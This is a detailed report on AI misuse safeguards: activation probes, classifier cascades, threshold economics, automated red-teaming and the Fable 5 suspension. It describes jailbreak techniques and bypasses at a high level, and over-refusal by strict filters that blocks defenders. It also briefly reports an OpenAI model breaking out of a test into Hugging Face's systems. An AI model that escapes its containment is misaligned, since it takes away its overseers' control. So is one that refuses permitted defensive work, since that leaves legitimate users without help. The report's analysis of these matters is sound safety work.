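A cascade gets cheaper still if the first check reuses work that the protected model has already done. The model's activations for each token contain a good deal of information about what the text means. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. Its score after token *t* is

$$p_t = \sigma(\bar{z}_t), \qquad \bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w^{\top}\psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

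Here *ψ* is the list of activations for one token, *w* holds the learned weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe averages over the last *M* tokens, 16 in Anthropic's version, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4, the token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 is −3.25, which gives less than 4%. A run of 16 tokens that each score 3 would give about 95%. In live use, Anthropic replaces this average with one that gradually reduces the weight of older tokens, because the program then needs to store only one number.

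Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only later diverge. If training gave every token equal weight, the probe would learn to score that paragraph as halfway to harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's contribution to the loss by

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar{z}_j/\tau}}$$

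The highest-scoring tokens get most of the weight, and a smaller *τ* concentrates it further. In a harmful exchange, the probe has to give some part a high score, but it can give the opening a low one. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single false alarm can interrupt the answer.

Probes need very little computation. On a version of Google's Gemma model with 27 billion weights, a probe that uses every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

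The newer probe did better. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data, with every classifier again set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and beat one about a third of that size. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which matters because scientists will encounter the filter.

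Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, even though the second pair needed more compute. The probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe and the Haiku classifier made more independent errors. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, the pair misses 10% when both always miss the same ones, but only 1% when their errors are unrelated. The real improvement will fall between these extremes. The researchers chose the best mix using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, though an equal mix did almost as well.

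In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a Haiku classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

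| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 requests | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

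The new architecture uses about one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Most of the reduction in refusals, however, doesn't depend on it. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. That result needs some caution because, although participants in the bounty programme found no attack on the earlier cascade that got detailed answers to all eight questions, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort.

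### Long prompts and agents

Other companies have adopted probes for cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests are especially hard to tell apart. Google DeepMind's main difficulty was the length of its users' prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) placed attacks inside prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over the entire prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average over so many tokens.

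Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt instead can cause many false alarms, because a probe has more chances to make a mistake over a million tokens. One design based on peak scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers settled on using the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, though they had trained it only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

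Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and a language model judges the cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer weighted errors, a difference within the margin of error. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini products.

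When another model disguised harmful requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Long agent sessions pose a further problem because they can mix harmful steps with ordinary work. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. The probe has about 350,000 weights, compared with Beam's 501 billion, and carries a running summary from token to token. Its training data came from more than 52,000 sessions, which language models divided into over a million passages, labelling each one. These labels let the probe learn to flag a harmful request, stop flagging while the model refused, and flag again if the model later complied.

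The researchers set the probe and several language models to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 10.8% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, caught 72.7% and flagged 7.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it had trained on labels from the same process that labelled the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. When the researchers counted whole sessions, the two were nearly equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's advantage is mainly in finding where the harm occurs, which matters if the system is to step in at the right moment.

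Alfano and colleagues then replayed successful attacks that an automated red teamer had made on Beam. With the probe, the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, 16 of the 88 harmful tasks still had at least one attack that got through, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56%, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%.

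Even a probe that uses little compute can slow a product down, because the system can't release text until the probe has scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing a chip with Beam, the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss in total output from 4.8% to 0.6%.

An operator can avoid waiting for the probe by running it separately from the answer, but an alert may then come too late to stop anything. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run probes either way. If a blocking probe takes too long to respond, the operator has to decide whether to let the request through unchecked or stop it. Stopping it is safer, but a fault in the probe could then shut down the whole product.

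### Retraining after a new attack

Every classifier eventually misses an attack, so it matters how quickly developers can fix it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that developers concentrate on blocking new jailbreaks quickly after the first few appear. In their best method, a language model writes many variations on the observed attacks, and the developer trains an input classifier on them. With one example of each attack strategy, this method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15.

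This method still depends on somebody noticing an attack first. Developers now produce many of the attacks themselves, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Reflection AI's red-teaming agent can backtrack, try a different approach and alter what the target's tools return. Against Beam, it succeeded on 84 of 100 harmful tasks using up to 256 requests per task, while an older automated method succeeded on 54. The resulting sessions became training data for the probe, whose accuracy was still improving when that data reached a million labelled passages.

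Anthropic has a similar system called Anvil. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on a biology classifier. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 biology test combinations and matched them in the other.

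That result is a reason to give less weight to human red-teaming hours, because a classifier that withstands 1,700 hours of human effort may still have serious weaknesses that a good automated attacker could find in a few hours. Anvil broke through the safeguards in all 24 of its cybersecurity tests, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each time. Developers would do better to report both human and automated testing.

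Automated attackers may still miss some of the ways real users misuse a model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for this misuse in live traffic. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation involved potential harm and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

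On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures don't reflect harmful conversations that both systems missed. A jailbreak that deceives the model about a user's purpose might also distort its assessment. But since June 2026, Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed and to help improve its other classifiers.

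### Messages that a weaker filter can't understand

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some attacks to survive any amount of retraining. A filter has to use much less computing power than the model it protects, so an attacker could, in principle, hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter can't.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful requests disguised as puzzles from harmless requests. A filter could block everything that looks like a puzzle, but it would also block harmless puzzles. The paper also identifies a setting in which no efficient output filter works.

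The result for input filters concerns filters that run separately from the model. It might not apply to a probe, because a probe uses activations that the model computes while solving the puzzle. But the hidden meaning may not appear in those activations in a form that such a simple calculation can detect, and Google's probe missed many requests with much cruder disguises.

As with other fixes, the practical aim is to make attacks difficult. The proof shows that undetectable attacks can exist, but doesn't measure how hard they are to carry out against a commercial product or how good the answers would be. Disguising a request often makes the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. An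 attacker without scientific training would struggle to tell which answers were wrong.

An attacker's chance of success also falls as a project requires more steps. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, based on their most successful red teamer. If the project has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is about 0.6%. Real steps are probably not independent, since an attack that works on one question may well work on the next, so this figure probably overstates the protection.

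The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker's tools, which are improving quickly. In a different kind of test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts had needed about 102,200. Anthropic can use Anvil to find weaknesses before attackers do, but capable attackers will presumably build similar systems, which may need only hours to defeat a classifier that would take a person weeks.

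## Where to set a classifier's threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Choosing the threshold is difficult because harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Suppose a product receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 950 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are right. In general,

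$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. When *π* is this small, reducing *f* helps far more than increasing *t*. Catching every harmful request would hardly change the 9%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%.

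A second classifier can recheck whatever the first one flags. It might, for example, keep 95% of the correct alarms and remove 95% of the false ones.

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First classifier alone | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Both classifiers | about 903 | about 500 | 64% |

However, the number of harmful requests that get through rises from 50 to about 98. A real second stage may also do worse than this one, because the harmless requests that the first classifier wrongly flags tend to be the ones that look most harmful.

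Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If people spend two minutes reading each flagged request, reviewing the first classifier's alarms takes about 365 hours, and reviewing the pair's takes 47. If the company closed an account after every alarm from the first classifier, it would punish about ten innocent users for each guilty one. But if an alarm only sends the request to a slightly weaker model, 10,000 false alarms in 10 million requests may be tolerable. It therefore makes sense to use a different threshold for each type of response to an alarm.

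### Benchmark rankings and low false positive rates

Companies often compare classifiers by their scores on a benchmark, and the most common scores say little about false positives in live traffic. One of them, F1, combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of attacks that the classifier catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

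Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for attacks and one for harmless prompts. If a test contains 100 of each and a detector classifies 90 of each correctly, its macro-F1 is 0.9. But on the 10 million requests above, the same detector would raise about a million false alarms and 900 correct ones.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several kinds of prompt-injection detector on 694 public prompts, then tested them on new prompts from the same sources and on three other collections. They measured macro-F1 and how many attacks each detector caught when its threshold allowed it to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of harmless prompts.

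The pairs below show some of the clearest reversals. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are fairly small language models that the researchers trained further as classifiers.

| Test | Detector | Macro-F1 | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Same sources as the training data | Meaning-based model that passes uncertain cases to another model | 0.85 | 0% |
| | Meaning-based model alone | 0.83 | 51% |
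| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa | 0.95 | 55% |
| | DeBERTa | 0.93 | 74% |
| Harmless prompts that look like attacks | Word-frequency model | 0.81 | 23% |
| | DeBERTa | 0.73 | 35% |
| Standard prompt injections | Meaning-based model with hand-written rules | 0.73 | 6% |
| | RoBERTa with hand-written rules | 0.64 | 12% |

In each pair, the detector with the better macro-F1 caught fewer attacks at the stricter setting. A company that chose the top detector in the table because of its benchmark score would have a filter that caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

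Some of these differences are uncertain. The test from familiar sources has only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%, and the last column therefore shows what each detector caught with no false alarms. DeBERTa's 35% also varied a lot between training runs. The standard injections are firmer evidence because that test has almost 2,000 harmless prompts. There, the detector with the better macro-F1 caught about half as many attacks as the other.

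The researchers suspect the scores are poorly calibrated, meaning a score of 0.9 doesn't correspond to a 90% chance of an attack, but they didn't measure this directly. They also used the test results to find the 1% threshold. A company has to choose its threshold before the attacks arrive, so it would probably do somewhat worse.

Even a 1% false positive rate is ten times the rate in the opening example. At 1%, a detector that caught 12% of attacks would raise about 850 false alarms for every correct alarm. Companies should compare classifiers at the false positive rate they can tolerate, using a large sample of their own harmless traffic. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a company needs around 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

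### The safety margin

The company then has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block to stop one more harmful one. Suppose lowering the threshold in the opening example raises the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 98%, and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The filter stops 30 more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,300 for each additional harmful request stopped.

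Let *B* be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking a request is worthwhile when its probability of being harmful, *p*, satisfies

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the company should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Only about 0.075% of the extra requests blocked in the example are harmful, so the company should allow them at that ratio but block them if a miss is 10,000 times as bad. No one can say precisely how bad it is to help someone build a biological weapon, but the formula shows why a company might reasonably block requests it thinks are 99% likely to be innocent.

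The requests it blocks for this reason make up the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a second benefit of this margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so what they obtain falls within the margin and is probably harmless. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that unlock one specific harmful behaviour are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

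A wide margin also makes test findings harder to interpret. Testers can truthfully report that they got past the safeguards when they obtained only material the company had blocked as a precaution. The safeguards technically failed, but the danger may be small. Anthropic and the US government disagreed over such a finding in June 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The safety margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier Anthropic launch, and the biology classifier blocked nearly everything on the subject. Anthropic said the filters were stricter than it would like. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months to refine them.

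The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A rate per session can be much higher than the rate per request. If a session has 50 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of sessions will contain at least one. The average also hides large differences between users, since a biologist could set off the filter repeatedly while somebody planning a holiday may never do so. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the cybersecurity and biology filters as apparently quite sensitive and frustrating, but described Anthropic as consistent with its stated beliefs.

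In early tests of the safeguards, an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Soon after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's own conversational refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers in place.

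A report by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow (Fortune, 2026).

On June 12, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

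Officials said they had tried to avoid the export controls. One told Politico that they were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Officials reportedly thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security concern. Another senior official complained that Anthropic hadn't taken the request for a fix seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

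There was also a reported suspicion that someone in China had gained access to Mythos. Fortune wrote that the evidence was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House had never raised the issue.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It warned that if everyone had to recall models over findings this narrow, the leading developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

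Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Several could, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards gives its lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools.

These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that works on easy flaws might also work on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives nevertheless asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that the controls could help America's adversaries more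 than hurt them (Broadband Breakfast, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, supported the government.

On the public evidence, the finding alone seems too minor to justify withdrawing the model from everyone. But the officials' complaint was partly about how Anthropic responded, which is much harder for outsiders to judge.

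### The patch and the later updates

Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, so we can't work out how many programmers it interrupted for each bypass it stopped. Some increase was to be expected, because programmers ask for help finding and fixing flaws in code every day. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique.

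CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the patch. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also relies on the company for this assessment, which would be stronger evidence if CAISI published its own results. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government suspended the model.

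The biology classifier, by contrast, became less strict. On August 7, Anthropic announced a rewritten version that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. It lets through far more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and allows more help for doctors and nurses. If the mix of questions stayed the same, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer.

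Unlike raising a threshold, retraining can reduce both false positives and misses if the classifier gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. But it gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separation of harmful and harmless requests and how much from a more permissive boundary.

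In August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of classifying such requests with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the request may be unable to distinguish that project from an attempt to make a poison.

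The cybersecurity filter became more permissive in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the company's coding tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. The reduction came partly from more precise classifiers and partly from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. The model still hands over requests to write exploits or test a system by attacking it.

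Two months earlier, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block one way of getting the model to find vulnerabilities, and it also wrongly blocked some programmers' harmless requests. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic had always described the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work. But they suggest that Anthropic made the July patch more to get the model back into use than because it saw any danger in the behaviour.

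Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 keeps strong safeguards in both subjects, and that the company has expanded the programmes that let vetted organisations use Mythos instead.

### Falling back instead of refusing

When Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model, the user sees a notice. For most harmless requests, falling back is much better than refusing, because Opus can usually still explain a lab result or fix a bug.

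Fallback therefore reduces *B*, the cost of a false positive, and makes a lower threshold easier to justify. It also reduces the benefit of blocking, because the weaker model may give a harmful request some help. If that help does harm *W*, blocking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{B}{B + H - W}$$

Suppose refusing a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and missing a harmful one does 1,000. The classifier should then block requests with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the company instead sends flagged requests to a weaker model, which does a harmless user only 0.1 units of harm and gives attackers half as much help, the threshold falls to about 0.02%. The company can then justify a safety margin that includes requests a fifth as likely to be harmful.

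If the weaker model is just as useful to the attacker, *H* and *W* are equal, and fallback inconveniences harmless users without preventing any harm. The July patch came close to this. It sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Fallback makes more sense for work that the weaker model can't do, and only if that model has adequate safeguards of its own.

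It also doesn't work in every setting. When Anthropic ran its models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well they operate a computer, tasks that triggered the safeguards scored zero. An agent halfway through a long job may have the same problem if no other model can take over.

When a fallback is visible, attackers can tell that the classifier flagged their request and keep changing it until the notice disappears. Anthropic gave this as a reason for initially hiding the safeguard that weakened Fable 5's help with AI development. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to withstand probing, which takes time to get right, while a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner with very few false positives.

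But when a safeguard is hidden, users can't tell a deliberately worse answer from an ordinary mistake. They might abandon a good idea because the model handled it badly, or trust work they should have checked. Anthropic apologised within days, made the fallback visible, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A visible fallback seems better even with more false positives, because users can at least report the ones they know about.

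### The cost to defenders

Security professionals run into these filters more than almost anyone, because much of their work looks like an attack. Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that strict filters slow defenders down without hindering attackers.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud-based model refused to analyse the evidence. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Hugging Face's business is hosting such models, and Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so easily.

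Attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them, or remove the safety training from one whose weights they have. Bianco also thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability that once made the filters worth tolerating. The article recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep another model ready for when they do.

The complaint about strict filters is fair, but it is a little weaker if open-weight models are nearly as good as the blocked one. A defender who prepares in advance then loses little by using an open-weight model, though few teams can set one up in the middle of an attack. Strict filters hurt defenders most when the blocked model is far better than the alternatives, which is also when they keep the most from attackers.

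Anthropic's answer is partly that it never meant to block most defensive work. It lists tasks that its classifiers should allow, including fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents and taking malware apart to see how it works. Any blocks on this work are probably false positives from the safety margin. They still hinder analysts, as in Bianco's example of a failed request to unscramble a piece of malware, but a better classifier could solve the problem without any change to the rules.

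For riskier work, such as writing exploits to test a client's defences, the request often doesn't show whether the user has permission. Moving the threshold therefore only changes whether the company wrongly blocks more authorised users or wrongly helps more unauthorised ones. For this work, Anthropic instead relies on Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers on launch day, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

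Checking who the users are changes *π* in the opening calculation. If one request in 10,000 from the general public is harmful but only one in a million from verified security teams, about 0.1% of the same classifier's alarms about those teams would be correct. Nearly every blocked request would then come from a defender, so a looser filter makes sense for these teams. But a team has to apply before it needs the access, because an approval that arrives a week after a break-in comes too late to help stop it.

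## Usage policies: writing the rules and enforcing them

A request to break into a computer system can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on facts missing from the request, such as whether the system's owner has agreed to a test. A company has to decide in advance how to treat such requests, and it records many of these decisions in its usage policy. Publishing a new rule takes minutes, but most of the work comes afterwards, when staff adapt it for training, filters and reviewers.

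### How one rule reaches the other layers

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team that writes the company's usage policy also works on training, testing, filters and account enforcement. The policy bans creating malware, for example, which is software made to damage or spy on computers. Before a release, the team tests the model on clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. A Claude model grades the answers against the policy, and people check the grades. If the model does badly, staff can change how training rewards such answers or edit the system prompt.

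Once the product is running, classifiers look for violations of the same rule. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, the software can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer, and in a few cases it can stop the model from answering. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or a closed account.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes several ways the company enforces its rule against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI removes such material from its training data. It compares every uploaded image with a list of hashes, which are short codes calculated from known illegal images, and runs a separate classifier on uploads and generated pictures to find new illegal images. It reports confirmed cases to the authorities. The hash list is a blocklist for pictures, which rarely flags the wrong image but can only detect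 images that somebody has already found.

A rule can lose part of its meaning each time it is converted into training data or a classifier. If the people or models labelling examples understand "malware" differently from the policy writers, the classifier learns the labellers' definition. Staff also have to update every system that applies the policy when it changes. If they retrain the model to answer a newly permitted question but forget to update the classifier, the classifier will still block the question.

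Test findings can also prompt changes, and some call for a new safeguard more than a new prohibition. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. The company built new detection methods and gave itself the option of switching off the tool for suspicious accounts. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, to test when Claude might give outdated voting information. Users asking about voting had broken no rule, so there was nobody to ban and little reason to refuse their questions. Anthropic added a banner that sent users to a service with official information.

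### Four categories of cybersecurity use

In July 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, hiding from security software, sending stolen data to an attacker | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by attacking it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
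| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Suppose somebody working on a hospital's booking software makes four requests to a model in one conversation. Asking it to fix a known flaw is benign. Asking it to search for more flaws is low-risk if other models could find them and high-risk if they couldn't. Asking it to write code that exploits one of the flaws is high-risk, and asking it to add a component that encrypts the hospital's files for ransom is prohibited.

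The search for more flaws is hard to classify because its category depends on how difficult the flaws are, and a classifier has to decide whether to allow the search before anyone knows that. It can use clues, such as how complex the code is, but it will sometimes be wrong.

The exploit poses a different problem because professional testers and criminals write the same code. Anthropic distinguishes them by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A more precisely worded policy can't settle this, since anyone can claim to have permission.

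Even the rule for prohibited uses blocks some work that defenders do. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise getting past security software or moving data out of a network to check whether anyone notices. It blocks both because they also appear often in real attacks and can do serious harm. This too is a judgement, but Anthropic made it once for all users, and they can read the result.

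The rules also determine which classifier covers which kind of misuse. An email designed to trick someone into installing malware is a prohibited cyber use, but one that only tricks the recipient into sending money counts as fraud, which is outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic says that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. A tester who gets Fable 5 to write the fraudulent email hasn't found a failure of the cybersecurity classifiers, so retraining them would be the wrong fix.

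### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier is trained on labeled examples, not on the policy text, so changing the rules usually requires new labels and more training. Some newer classifiers take the policy text as input along with each message and check the message against it, so staff can change the filter by editing that text.

Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) was an early step in this direction. Meta trained it on a fixed list of risks, but because it is a language model, a developer can put a different list in its prompt, with a few examples. With examples, it did better than OpenAI's moderation service on OpenAI's own test data. However, *DynaGuard* (2025), which describes a later classifier of this kind, notes that without examples, Llama Guard adapts poorly to new rules on subjects unrelated to toxic language.

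In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download in two sizes. It takes a policy and some content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, which no general safety classifier would look for. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company already used a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner. With a new product, OpenAI often starts with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns the real risks. Revising the policy this way takes less time than retraining a classifier.

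This flexibility uses a lot of computation. In some recent launches, up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute went to safety reasoning. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content to check, and it sometimes runs the slower check while the user is reading the answer. A conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, so it may be the better choice for a complex risk whose rules rarely change.

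OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy when several policies apply at once. The larger model got every policy right on 46.3% of test items, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. This measure is strict, since a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time.

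*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle longer rulebooks. It used 1,000 conversations and asked each model to list exactly which rules a conversation broke. At the first of three levels, each policy had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only when the user has a deadline. The third rewrote everything in invented terms that the policy defined, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about safety.

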